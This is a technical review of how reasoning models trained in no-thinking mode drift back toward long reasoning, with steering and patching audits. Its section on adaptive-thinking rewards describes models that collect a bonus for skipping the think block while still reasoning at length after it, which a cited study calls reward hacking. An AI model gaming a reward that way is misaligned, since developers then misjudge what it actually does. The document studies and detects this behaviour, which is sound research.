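*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives a well-known rival explanation for why answers grow longer under GRPO. It attributes part of the growth to the original GRPO formula, which divides each response's contribution by its own length. A long wrong response then gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one, so training favors longer wrong responses.

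Zhu's runs did not have that bias. They averaged the loss over all tokens together, as *DAPO* (2025) does, so a wrong token gets the same penalty in a long response as in a short one.

Averaging over tokens also means that the advantages within a group may no longer cancel exactly, as Huang and colleagues show. Every token is given its response's advantage, so the positive side gets more total weight if the correct responses are longer than the wrong ones, and the negative side gets more if the wrong ones are longer. Whether this helped or hindered reversion in Zhu's runs depends on which responses were longer.

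### One gradient step

Zhu and colleagues then tested where the training signal pushes the model. They attached a fresh adapter to the original 8B model, computed the GRPO gradient on the 2,990 responses from the mixed groups, took a single step and measured α again. They repeated this with other weights on the same responses:

| Weights on the responses | Change in α |
|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
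| Positive advantages only | +0.0072 |
| Negative advantages only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| +1 for every response | +0.0006 |

The positive and negative parts don't add up to the full signal because the optimizer, Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount in its first step, 0.00001 here. The gradient determines only the direction. Every row therefore describes a step of the same size, so the rows can be compared fairly.

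The last two rows are controls. Giving every response a weight of +1 trains the model on its own answers, good and bad, and hardly moves α. So further training in no-thinking mode doesn't by itself push the model towards thinking. The result also suggests that uneven response lengths aren't the main cause. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each group but assigns them to responses at random, and the movement towards thinking mode disappears. The shuffled value comes from one random draw and isn't zero, so a change of about 0.002 is probably noise. The change with the unshuffled weights is more than three times as large.

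So the push depends on which responses were correct. It is less certain that the push depends on those responses being thinking-like. Correct responses may differ from wrong ones in other ways, such as more careful algebra, that move the activations in the same direction. One could test this by taking the step only on pairs of correct and wrong responses with equal think scores. If α still rose, the explanation would have to include some difference other than think score.

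### Small steps that add up

A shift of 0.0075 is about 1/75 of the 0.56 that the full run reached. Zhu and colleagues used α for this test because one step changes the text too little to measure.

The shift grew steadily across the run's checkpoints, with α at 0.13 after 15 steps and about 0.55 after 67. By our arithmetic, α rose by 0.009 per step at first and by 0.008 per step afterwards. Each step contained four weight updates, so an average update moved α by about 0.002, less than a third of the movement in the one-step test. That seems plausible, because after its first step Adam averages over successive gradients, and the parts that point in different directions cancel out. The part that favours correct, slightly more thinking-like responses keeps the same sign from batch to batch, so it remains after averaging.

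The process probably also reinforces itself. After each update, the model writes a new set of responses with slightly more self-correction than the last, and the reward selects among those. Liu and Honavar saw the same gradual increase with GRPO. When they fine-tuned the models to imitate written-out reasoning, the drift had reached its final level by their first checkpoint, after 25 steps.

Someone who watches only accuracy during training will notice reversion late. At the 15-step checkpoint, accuracy was 19.4%, barely above the untrained model's and a gain too small for the test to detect. But answers had already grown from 2,700 to 3,500 tokens, and reflection words had about doubled, to 2.8 per answer.

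### Why the KL penalty didn't stop it

The KL penalty, which pulls the model towards its old short answers, did not prevent reversion here, probably because the two modes differ greatly at the first token and very little after it. On the original models' no-thinking answers, Zhu and colleagues measured a KL divergence between the modes of 17 to 20 nats at the first token and only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token after that.

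The rest of this argument is our own arithmetic and does not come from their paper. A divergence of 17 nats means that a typical thinking-mode opening has a probability of roughly one in 24 million in no-thinking mode. The 8B run produced about 86,000 responses, so it almost certainly never sampled such an opening and could not reinforce one. After the first token, the two modes' predictions are mostly similar. A "wait" in the middle of a solution is unusual in no-thinking mode but does occur, since the untrained model wrote more than one reflection word per answer. Training could therefore sample and reward these passages without changing the first token.

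The penalty was too small to discourage this. Suppose the model kept its usual first token and behaved exactly as in thinking mode for the rest of a 7,200-token answer. At 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token, the total divergence would be about 144 to 216 nats. With a coefficient of 0.001, that reduces the reward by 0.14 to 0.22. Raising accuracy from 17% to 43% with rewards of ±1 increases the reward by 0.52 on average. The gain exceeds the penalty even for a complete switch, and the trained model switched only partially, so its penalty was smaller.

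This comparison is rough because the divergence comes from short stretches of the original model's text and could be larger in the middle of a long self-correction, and because the gain on the training questions may not match the gain on AIME. Still, it suggests that the coefficient matters. At *DeepSeekMath*'s value of 0.04, the same complete switch would incur a penalty of 6 to 9 units, more than any reward could offset. Smaller shifts would still gain more reward than they lose to the penalty, but the heavier penalty would also hold back improvements unrelated to thinking mode.

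Neither team reports a run with a KL coefficient above 0.001. Liu and Honavar set theirs to zero and saw strong drift, and Zhu and colleagues saw strong drift at 0.001, so a penalty that small offers no visible protection. It is also a common setting, and is the default in the widely used open-source training library verl, according to its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. Some researchers leave the penalty out on purpose. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites researchers who argue against any KL term in this kind of training because it restricts exploration and takes up memory.

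### Learning only from correct or only from wrong responses

An earlier experiment by a different team complicates the one-step result. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B in no-thinking mode on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. GRPO brought it to 93.9% on the test problems, close to the 94.5% of thinking mode. Training only on wrong responses, by making them less likely, did just as well, at 94.0%, while training only on correct responses brought no improvement.

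In the one-step test, by contrast, positive advantages alone moved α almost as far as the full signal. The results probably differ because the two experiments weighted correct responses differently. GRPO gives a correct response little weight when most of the group is correct, and none when the whole group is. The 2025 experiment weighted every correct response equally, including those to questions the model always solves, and most of these would be ordinary short solutions. That resembles the control that gave every response a weight of +1, which hardly moved α either. A single step also can't show what a whole run of positive-only training would do.

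Zhu, Xia and colleagues explain the success of the wrong-only training by its effect on individual tokens. Lowering the probability of a token in a wrong response raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. In a model that learned long reasoning before the short mode, those alternatives presumably include stopping to recheck. If so, penalizing short wrong answers also encourages long reasoning, and a developer can't avoid reversion just by no longer rewarding long correct ones.

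All of these runs used mathematics, where rechecking a calculation often helps. The proposed mechanism requires correct responses to be more thinking-like than wrong ones, which may not be true for tasks such as recalling a fact or translating a sentence. If it isn't, the same training should bring back less reasoning or none. The test in Zhu and colleagues' paper takes little compute and could check this before a long run. It involves sampling a few thousand responses from the untrained model, scoring how thinking-like they are, and seeing whether the correct ones score higher.

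## Rewarding a model for skipping thinking: how it collects the bonus while still reasoning

In the runs described so far, the prompt closed the think block and the reward depended only on the answer. Some developers instead let the model choose whether to think, and add a bonus for skipping the block. They want it to answer easy questions directly and think about hard ones, so that nobody has to switch thinking on or off. The bonus depends only on whether the first token is the closing think tag, so a response can get the bonus and still contain long reasoning after the tag. We call this implicit thinking.

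AdaptThink and AutoThink, two methods of this kind, both start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. These models think before practically every answer, so at first there are almost no no-thinking responses to reward. For AdaptThink, Zhang and colleagues therefore set the first token themselves during training, starting half of the responses with the closing tag and half with a typical thinking opener such as "Alright". For AutoThink, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, put three dots after the opening tag. With this "ellipsis prompt", the model sometimes closes the block at once and sometimes writes a full chain of thought. Before training, which of the two it did was unrelated to how hard the question was.

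### AdaptThink's objective

Zhang and colleagues begin with a constrained problem. The model should skip thinking as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original model:

maximize E[1(y₁ = closing tag)] subject to E[R(x, y)] ≥ E[R(x, y′)]

Here x is a question, y a response from the model in training and y′ a response from the frozen original. R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the indicator 1(·) is 1 if the first token y₁ is the closing tag. To make this trainable, they move the constraint into the objective with a weight λ:

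maximize E[1(y₁ = closing tag) + λ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))]

Dividing by λ and writing δ for 1/λ gives the bonus. They also replace R(x, y′) with R̄_ref(x), the original model's average score on 16 responses sampled before training. The advantage of a response is then:

A(x, y) = δ · 1(y₁ = closing tag) + R(x, y) − R̄_ref(x)

The default δ is 0.05, which is worth five percentage points of accuracy.

With a fixed λ, the constraint becomes a penalty, and a large enough bonus can make up for lost accuracy. At δ = 0.1, the 1.5B model skipped the thinking block in 83.5% of its answers to AIME 2024, and its average accuracy over three benchmarks fell half a point below the original model's. The derivation also assumes that the model did not think if its response starts with the closing tag. That was nearly true of the original model, but the objective does not ensure that it stays true.

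Even with δ = 0, the trained 1.5B model skipped the block on 70% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that direct answers may have an inherent advantage on simple questions. But the original model was 9.2 points less accurate on GSM8K without thinking than with it, so training probably improved the no-thinking answers.

### When implicit thinking pays

AutoThink's basic reward for a no-thinking response is 2 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. For a thinking response, the reward is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Tu and colleagues penalized wrong no-thinking responses more heavily so that the model would skip thinking only when it was likely to be right.

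Suppose a short direct solution to a question is correct with probability s, and long reasoning is correct with probability q, wherever it appears in the response. The model can then respond in three ways, and the table gives the expected reward of each, using the original 1.5B model's accuracy in Zhang's tests. That accuracy was 67.2% without thinking and 80.6% with it on MATH500, and 14.0% without thinking and 29.4% with it on AIME 2024. We leave out R̄_ref because it is the same for every response to a question.

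| Response | AutoThink | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AdaptThink | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution, empty block | 3s − 1 | 1.02 | −0.58 | s + 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning inside the block | q | 0.81 | 0.29 | q + 0 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning after an empty block | 3q − 1 | 1.42 | −0.12 | q + 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

Under AutoThink's reward, implicit thinking beats openly labelled thinking when 3q − 1 > q, or when the accuracy q is above one half. On MATH500, implicit thinking is clearly the best of the three options. On AIME 2024, open thinking is best on average, but the average accuracy of 29.4% includes some questions that the model usually solves, and implicit thinking is better on those too. As accuracy rises during training, q exceeds one half on more questions.

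Under AdaptThink, implicit thinking gets a reward exactly δ higher than open thinking on every question. It also gets a higher reward than a direct solution whenever reasoning improves accuracy at all, so the intended behaviour, a short answer to an easy question, is the best choice only when long reasoning is no more accurate.

Reasoning may be less accurate after the closing tag than before it, but the bonus can make up for some of that loss. Under AutoThink, implicit thinking would still earn more reward than open thinking on MATH500 even at 61% accuracy, which is lower than the original model's accuracy with short answers. AdaptThink's smaller bonus makes up for a loss of up to five points.

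A tighter length limit on no-thinking responses would change these results. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, describe AdaptThink as having such a limit, but Zhang and colleagues report only a shared context limit of 16,000 tokens. The calculation holds under that shared limit as long as both kinds of reasoning fit.

A third method, *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025), creates the same incentive. It trains a model to begin each response with one of two control tokens, one for short answers and one for thinking. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct thinking answer earns 1 − γ, and any wrong answer earns −1. Reasoning at length under the "short" token therefore earns γq more on average than the same reasoning under the thinking token, where q is the probability of a correct answer.

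### How training gets there

The break-even point shows which kind of response earns the most reward, but training can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. Reasoning models do produce the kind that earns the most. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found in *When to Continue Thinking* that when these models skip the think block, they fill in missing reasoning while writing the answer.

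Once such responses appear, training makes them more common if they are correct more often, as it does under a fixed no-thinking prompt. AutoThink's reward strengthens this effect because a correct response earns three points more than a wrong one in no-thinking mode, where responses are meant to be short, but only one point more in thinking mode.

AutoThink trains in three stages. Tu and colleagues found that with the basic reward alone, the 1.5B model soon thought before every answer. This fits the table because a direct solution beats open thinking only if s exceeds (1 + q)/3, which is difficult to reach on hard questions. Stage 1 therefore lowers the rewards of whichever mode makes up more than half of a training batch, and Stage 2 returns to the basic reward. Stage 3 slightly lowers the reward for correct responses that are longer than the average correct response in their group. The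 reduction is about 0.05 at one standard deviation above the average, which is small compared with the no-thinking bonus.

The balancing in Stage 1 also moves the break-even point. If most responses are thinking responses, a correct one earns less than 1 and a wrong one less than 0. By our calculation, implicit thinking then increases the expected reward whenever q is larger than the share of no-thinking responses in the batch. With 80% thinking responses, 20% accuracy is enough. If no-thinking responses reach 75% of the batch, implicit thinking no longer increases the expected reward at any accuracy. The balancing therefore encourages relabelling most when the model thinks most. It classifies responses by their first token, so a model can bring the share of thinking responses down to one half without reasoning any less.

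### What Gan and colleagues measured

Gan and colleagues tested the released 1.5B models from all three methods, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. One AutoThink response, to an AIME problem about a woman's walk to a coffee shop, is an example of implicit thinking. Its first token is the closing tag, so it counts as no-thinking. It then reasons at length, using words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", writes the closing tag again, and gives the correct answer, 204 minutes. Without the first tag, it would have the structure of an ordinary thinking response. AutoThink's basic reward would give it 2 points instead of 1, which Gan and colleagues call reward hacking.

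The table gives the average length, in tokens, of the responses each model labelled as no-thinking. Minerva and Olympiad are two more sets of mathematics problems. For comparison, the first row gives Tu's figures for the untrained model under a no-thinking prompt.

| Model | AIME24 | Minerva | AMC23 | Olympiad | Share of AIME24 responses labelled no-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no-thinking prompt | 5,793 | 628 | 2,535 | 2,426 | all |
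| AutoThink, Stage 1 | 10,845 | 1,893 | 3,980 | 3,806 | 22.8% |
| AutoThink, Stage 2 | 7,870 | 4,995 | 5,024 | 5,521 | 19.0% |
| AutoThink, Stage 3 | 4,537 | 1,559 | 2,107 | 2,759 | 13.3% |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 4,076 | 961 | 1,499 | 2,314 | 44.2% |
| Thinkless | none | 372 | 367 | 467 | 0% |

After Stage 1, AutoThink's no-thinking responses on AIME24 were nearly as long as its thinking responses, which averaged 11,976 tokens. In Stage 2, the no-thinking responses got shorter on AIME24 but longer on the other three sets. They became much shorter in Stage 3, when length began to affect the reward.

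The figure of 10,845 tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. Tu and colleagues trained Stage 1 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, so a response that long would have reached the limit before giving an answer and earned no reward. Some of the length may be repetition that only a higher test limit allows. The test limit can make a large difference to length. On AIME24, the untrained model averaged 5,793 tokens in Tu's tests, with a limit of 32,000, and 2,190 in Zhang's, with a limit of 16,000, with similar accuracy (15.8% and 14.0%). The two teams also used somewhat different no-thinking prompts.

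AdaptThink's responses are shorter than the untrained model's on AIME24, AMC23 and Olympiad, but about 50% longer on Minerva. However, the trained model chooses which questions to answer without thinking, and these are probably the easier ones, so the comparison could hide some growth in length. Thinkless wrote short answers when it skipped thinking, but it skipped thinking on at most 5% of the questions in any of Gan's test sets. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned it on paired short and long answers before the reward training, which may explain why its short mode stayed short despite the incentive.

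Gan and colleagues also trained a model with AutoThink's basic reward and measured how many of its no-thinking responses on Minerva, AMC23 and Olympiad contained words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Double-Check". The share was 3.9% after 100 steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500, so a study that stopped at step 300 would have found only a modest problem. In a second run, with a length cap added to the reward, the share was 5.1% at step 500. This is the best evidence that the reward causes implicit thinking, because the reward was what differed between the two runs.

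### The developers' own checks

Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem and checked for it. For the questions on which AdaptThink chose no-thinking, they compared its responses with the original model's no-thinking responses. They counted a response as implicit thinking if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".

| Model | Implicit thinking, original → AdaptThink | Tokens, original → AdaptThink |
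|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8.2% → 7.9% | 665 → 826 |
| 7B | 0.9% → 4.2% | 341 → 426 |

Zhang and colleagues call the increase in the 7B model slight. It is small in absolute terms, but the rate more than quadrupled. Length grew by about a quarter in both models, so most of the growth probably came from fuller solutions.

Using the same questions for both models was sensible, but it made the test easy. The 7B model skipped the thinking block on 99.6% of GSM8K, 76.6% of MATH500 and only 6.3% of AIME 2024, and at most about 2% of the responses in the check could have come from AIME. Thinking raised the original 7B model's accuracy by only 2.8 points on GSM8K, so implicit thinking could add little there. It raised accuracy by 29.3 points on AIME, where the trained model nearly always thought openly.

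That last fact is surprising, since AdaptThink's reward should favor implicit thinking on AIME too. The likely reason is that the original 7B model scored 24.2% on AIME without thinking and 53.5% with it. Open thinking was therefore far better from the first step, and a bonus of 0.05 could not make up the difference. No-thinking responses would have had to grow much longer to earn a similar reward.

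The AdaptThink runs were also shorter than Gan's, although they used larger batches. Zhang and colleagues released the 1.5B model from step 300 and the 7B model from step 150, choosing these checkpoints for their balance of accuracy and response length. Choosing a checkpoint by length tends to exclude models whose no-thinking responses have already grown long.

Tu and colleagues checked AutoThink by counting how often certain kinds of words appeared per 1,000 tokens on MATH500. Words of self-doubt and deliberation became much rarer, especially in no-thinking responses. Words for checking and calculating were slightly more common in no-thinking responses than in thinking ones. Tu and colleagues still list reasoning after the closing tag as a limitation of their method.

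MATH500 is again a fairly easy test. The final 1.5B model answered most of it without thinking, with 90.1% accuracy and an average of 1,592 tokens. One of Tu's examples shows how such a response can improve without self-correction. The task is to rotate one complex number around another by 45 degrees. Under a no-thinking prompt, the untrained model lost the imaginary part in the first subtraction and reached a wrong answer in 308 tokens. AutoThink's no-thinking response wrote out each step and reached the correct answer, 6 − 5i, in 1,013 tokens. It begins "Okay, so I need to find", like a typical think block, but the steps shown lead to the result without backtracking.

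Another test in the same paper is less reassuring. Tu and colleagues closed the think block in the prompt for every question, so the trained model could not skip thinking only on the easy ones. The table compares the final 1.5B AutoThink model with the untrained one on five benchmarks.

| Model and prompt | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
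| Untrained, thinking | 48.6% | 10,633 | 27.5% | 17,322 |
| Untrained, no-thinking | 37.5% | 2,528 | 15.8% | 5,793 |
| AutoThink, thinking | 52.1% | 5,408 | 35.0% | 9,862 |
| AutoThink, no-thinking | 50.9% | 4,722 | 32.7% | 8,668 |

Before training, the model used four times as many tokens with the thinking prompt as with the no-thinking prompt and was 11 points more accurate. After training, it used only 15% more tokens with the thinking prompt and was about one point more accurate. Thinking responses had become shorter and no-thinking responses longer. Tu and colleagues interpret the small gap as a sign that the model had learned to compress its reasoning, and the shorter thinking responses support that. But on AIME24, the no-thinking responses were about 50% longer than before training and twice as accurate. Gan's figure for the same stage, 4,537 tokens, covers only the AIME24 questions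 on which the model itself skipped the thinking block.

These figures don't show what changed inside the models. Liu and Honavar point out that Gan and colleagues detect the behaviour from the text alone, by its length and reasoning words. The checks by Zhang's and Tu's teams also rely on text.

Anyone training a model with such a bonus can add Tu's test to the baseline measurements described earlier, by closing the thinking block in the prompt for every question and including problems where thinking used to help. Testing only an early checkpoint isn't enough, because most of the change in Gan's run came after step 300.

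## Testing how much of the accuracy gain comes from recovered thinking

The rise in accuracy from 17% to 43% in Zhu's Qwen3-8B could come from new mathematical skill or from an ability the model already had in thinking mode. Either would raise accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Longer answers with more self-correction fit recovered thinking better, but a model learning new techniques might also write more.

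Thinking leakage is the part of the gain that depends on reactivated thinking-mode behaviour. If it makes up most of the gain, a developer could have had the same accuracy by switching thinking on, without training. It also complicates comparisons between training methods, since the method with the best no-thinking score may be the one that restores thinking-mode behaviour most fully.

### Switching thinking back on

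The easiest test is to run the trained model in thinking mode. A model that has improved at mathematics should usually score higher in that mode too. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested it in both modes on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The table gives the average accuracy across the three competitions.

| Training | Thinking off | Thinking on |
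|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| GRPO in no-thinking mode | 23.7% | 64.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.0% | 63.0% |
| Self-distillation from a thinking teacher | 44.6% | 65.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning added 31 points of accuracy with thinking off and nothing with thinking on, so the gain is hard to explain as new mathematical skill. In the self-distillation run, the teacher was a copy of the same model in thinking mode, and the student learned to match its token probabilities while writing in no-thinking mode. When the teacher was also in no-thinking mode, the student reached only 20.4%. Some students of thinking teachers wrote a second closing think tag, although the prompt had already closed the thinking block. In the most affected condition, 69.9% of answers contained a second tag.

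The GRPO row is less informative because the gain in no-thinking mode was only 4.4 points. A flat score in thinking mode could also mean that a skill learned under one prompt did not carry over to the other. Going further requires changing the suspected cause inside the network and checking whether accuracy changes with it.

### Steering and patching

In activation steering, an experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction in activation space to the model's activations while it writes, without changing the weights or the prompt. If the model starts checking its work after the experimenter adds the difference between thinking and no-thinking activations, that difference helps cause the checking.

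*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from another. Unlike steering, which usually adds the same vector at every token, patching inserts a different saved value at each token.

Both methods can move the original model towards thinking, which tests whether this change is enough to raise accuracy. They can also move the trained model back, which tests whether its gain depends on the change.

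### The audit, step by step

Liu and Honavar used steering to audit 15 checkpoints of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B. They had trained each checkpoint with GRPO, supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, or on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that also sees the solution. They measured accuracy on the same 120 competition problems as before.

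1. Estimate the direction. Run the original model in both modes and average its layer-20 activations over all the tokens it writes. The thinking average minus the no-thinking average is the vector v.
2. Measure the drift. Average the trained model's no-thinking activations in the same way, and calculate how far they have moved along v from the original model's no-thinking average. A drift of 1 is the full distance between the modes.
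3. Steer the original model forward. In no-thinking mode, add a multiple of v at every token the model writes, and measure accuracy at several strengths.
4. Steer the trained model back. Subtract v multiplied by the drift from step 2, so that the model's average position along v returns to where it was before training. Liu and Honavar call this counter-steering.
5. Compute the leakage ratio, which is the share of the gain that disappears in step 4:

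λ = (A_trained − A_back) / (A_trained − A_original)

Here A_trained and A_original are the no-thinking accuracies of the trained and original models, and A_back is the trained model's accuracy under counter-steering.

The direction is easy to estimate. Liu and Honavar recomputed it from 120 training problems, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the original. The choice of layer matters more. Adding v once at layer 20 raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 17.8% to 33.5%, while the same procedure at five other depths reached at most 25.4%.

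After GRPO, Qwen3-8B's thinking and no-thinking modes were much closer together. The angle between their average activations narrowed from 11.31 to 5.48 degrees, and the distance between those averages fell by more than half.

### How much counter-steering removed

For example, the original Qwen3-8B scored 17.8% without thinking, and its final GRPO checkpoint scored 47.2%, a gain of 29.4 points. Counter-steering lowered the trained model's score by 12.3 points, to 34.9%. The leakage ratio is therefore 12.3 / 29.4, or 42%, and 17.1 points of the gain remain.

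Liu and Honavar interpret λ as a share only for the nine checkpoints that improved clearly and drifted towards thinking. The ratio becomes meaningless when the gain in the denominator is tiny. For example, it is 127% for one Qwen3-4B checkpoint that gained about three points.

| Checkpoint (training steps) | Original | Trained | Counter-steered | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO (500) | 17.8% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 42% |
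| Qwen3-8B, GRPO (200) | 17.8% | 44.7% | 31.5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised (50) | 17.8% | 41.7% | 26.7% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPSD (25) | 17.8% | 33.1% | 21.0% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO (450) | 16.0% | 44.5% | 31.2% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO (200) | 16.0% | 41.4% | 28.4% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised (75) | 16.0% | 40.8% | 26.1% | 59% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, GRPO (500) | 18.0% | 43.6% | 30.4% | 52% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, GRPO (200) | 18.0% | 30.4% | 24.3% | 49% |

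The ratio λ ranges from 42% to 79%, but a higher value doesn't necessarily mean more leakage. On Qwen3-8B, counter-steering lowered the OPSD checkpoint's accuracy by 12.1 points, about the same drop as for the final GRPO checkpoint. The OPSD checkpoint's λ is nearly twice as high because training had improved its accuracy by only half as much. Comparisons of training methods should therefore report the points removed and the points remaining as well as the ratio.

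### How much forward steering recovered

Forward steering raised the original models' accuracy without any training. At the best of five strengths, the gain was 92% to 110% of the gain made by the best trained checkpoints. Qwen3-8B reached 45.1% with steering, compared with 47.2% after GRPO.

This does not mean that leakage explains 92% or more of what training did. Both Qwen models needed a steering strength of 2 to reach that level, or twice the full distance between the modes, and GRPO had moved Qwen3-8B only about two thirds of that distance. The steered answers were also longer, averaging 14,587 tokens against 9,293 for the trained model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) checks for this problem by rescaling the steering vector to the size of the change that occurs naturally.

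Liu and Honavar report essentially the same check. When they moved the original Qwen3-8B forward by exactly the drift that GRPO had caused, its accuracy rose by 9.5 points. That is 32% of the training gain by our calculation, and the corresponding figures for the final GRPO checkpoints of Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM are 28% and 44%. These percentages are somewhat below the values of λ for the same checkpoints but of the same order. Across all 15 checkpoints, the forward and backward estimates differ by an average of 2.6 points of accuracy.

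The high recovery figure shows that the original model can do about as well as the trained one if something makes it think enough, whereas λ estimates how much of the gain depends on how far training moved the model.

### The same drift without a reward for correct answers

The audit also shows that reward isn't the only cause of the drift. On the Qwen models, supervised fine-tuning moved the activations about twice as far as GRPO at similar accuracy. For one pair of Qwen3-8B checkpoints, with accuracies of 40.8% and 42.3%, the standardized drift was 7.59 after fine-tuning and 3.29 after GRPO. This is not very surprising, since the fine-tuning examples were written-out reasoning. MiniCPM, whose own reasoning uses different words, mostly got worse when fine-tuned on the same examples, and its activations drifted the other way.

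He, Li and colleagues (2026) report a stranger result in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, because their method used neither long reasoning examples nor a reward. They began with the OPSD setup, in which the teacher has seen the solution, so it has less need to explore and gives lower probability to words like "wait". They then trained the student away from the teacher by raising the probability of tokens that were more probable under the student than under the teacher. Both models ran in no-thinking mode throughout.

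Qwen3-8B gained 47.3 points on AIME 2024 and reached 73.8%, with answers 3.8 times as long as before. When the teacher saw the solution to an unrelated problem instead, the model still reached 71.5%. The untrained model scored 75.6% with thinking on in Adhinarta's tests, so training with unrelated solutions and no answer checking restored almost all of the thinking-mode accuracy. With a stronger push, every answer reached the 32,000-token limit by step 60 and accuracy fell to zero.

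Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, found something similar. They also ran the student and teacher in no-thinking mode and showed the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 55.8%, compared with 45.0% when the teacher saw the solution to the same problem. Their loss nominally pulls the student towards the teacher, but it uses the kind of clipping that pushed the student away from the teacher in He's runs.

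Developers can't rely on removing the correctness reward to prevent reversion, because any training that makes exploratory words more likely in no-thinking mode can bring long reasoning back.

### Exchanging activations between the two models

Zhu and colleagues tested their trained Qwen3-8B by patching, with the original model running alongside it. To find the part of the activations that separates the modes, they first recorded how the original model's activations on its own no-thinking answers differed between the two prompts, as they did for α, but this time with 128 training questions.

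From these differences, Zhu and colleagues built an eight-dimensional "think subspace" at each layer. One direction is the average difference, and the other seven capture the largest remaining variation from token to token. In the main experiment, the trained model wrote an answer while the original model read the same tokens. At the output of every layer but the last, the team replaced the trained model's component inside the subspace with the original model's:

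h_target ← h_target + Q Qᵀ (h_source − h_target)

The columns of Q are the eight directions, so Q Qᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. The trained model is the target here and the original model is the source. In the reverse experiment, the original model writes the answer and receives the trained model's component.

For comparison, the team patched the eight directions in which no-thinking activations vary the most, and eight random directions. Each condition included two answers to each of the 90 AIME problems. We converted the published accuracies into numbers of correct answers out of 180.

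| Directions patched | Correct, trained model writing | Gain removed | Correct, original model writing | Gain transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 (41.1%) | – | 34 (18.9%) | – |
| Think subspace | 44 (24.4%) | 75% | 54 (30.0%) | 50% |
| Highest-variance subspace | 65 (36.1%) | 22% | 44 (24.4%) | 25% |
| Random subspace | 75 (41.7%) | −3% | 38 (21.1%) | 10% |

Training had added 40 correct answers, and patching eight of the 4,096 dimensions removed 30 of them. The average answer also shrank from 7,000 tokens to 4,200, and its reflection words fell from 13 to 3.9. In the reverse experiment, the original model gained 20 correct answers, half of what training had added, and wrote longer answers with more self-correction.

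These percentages come from few answers. An accuracy of 41.1% measured on 180 answers has a standard error of √(0.411 × 0.589 / 180), or 3.7 points. If we treat all the answers as independent, the 95% range is about 40% to 110% for the share removed and about 13% to 87% for the share transferred. The same calculation for the worked example from Liu and Honavar's audit, with 1,920 answers per condition, gives a λ of 42% plus or minus 9 points. None of these ranges includes the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

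The main comparison, which Zhu and colleagues planned in advance, is between the think subspace and the highest-variance subspace in the trained model. The difference is 11.7 points, more than the margin of about 9. In the reverse experiment, the think subspace leads by only 5.6 points, which is within the margin. The evidence that the trained model depends on the think subspace is therefore stronger than the evidence that this subspace alone can transfer the gain.

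### Why one direction did less in Zhu's experiment

Patching only the average difference, a single direction, removed 22% of the gain. Liu and Honavar also used a single direction and removed 42% of the gain in the same model after a comparable run. Some of this gap may be chance, because the 22% corresponds to nine answers and has a margin of error of about 40 points, but the two experiments also removed different things.

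In Zhu's patching, the model reads the same text after each of two prompts, so the resulting direction contains only the effect of the prompt. Liu and Honavar's direction also reflects differences between the texts the model itself writes in each mode.

Zhu and colleagues also tried this second kind of direction in a separate steering experiment. They estimated it from the original model's own responses in each mode and added it at layer 18. Adding it at full strength raised accuracy in no-thinking mode from 18.9% to 60.0%, although 24% of the answers hit the token limit. Neither team reports steering with a same-text direction, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of text.

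Patching also removes less than counter-steering does. When the original model reads the trained model's answer, the second thoughts in that answer affect its activations too. Patching replaces only what differs between the models on that text, so the influence of the text itself remains. Liu and Honavar confirmed this influence by having a model reread steered text without any steering, and its activations were still shifted towards thinking at every depth. Counter-steering subtracts the whole average drift, including the part that comes from the text.

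The other seven directions in Zhu's subspace matter because an average can't represent changes that differ between tokens. For instance, training might make rechecking more likely at the end of a calculation but not elsewhere. Patching can undo such a change token by token, while a constant vector is too weak at some tokens and too strong at others.

### Could the interventions just be damaging the model?

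Any sufficiently rough interference with a network lowers its accuracy, so a drop under counter-steering or patching doesn't by itself show that the gain came from thinking. The best evidence that the drop isn't just damage is that adding the same directions to the original model *raises* its accuracy. Accuracy also rose in two checkpoints that had drifted away from thinking during training, where subtracting the negative drift amounts to adding v. It went from 16.2% to 17.9% in one and from 6.8% to 8.5% in the other.

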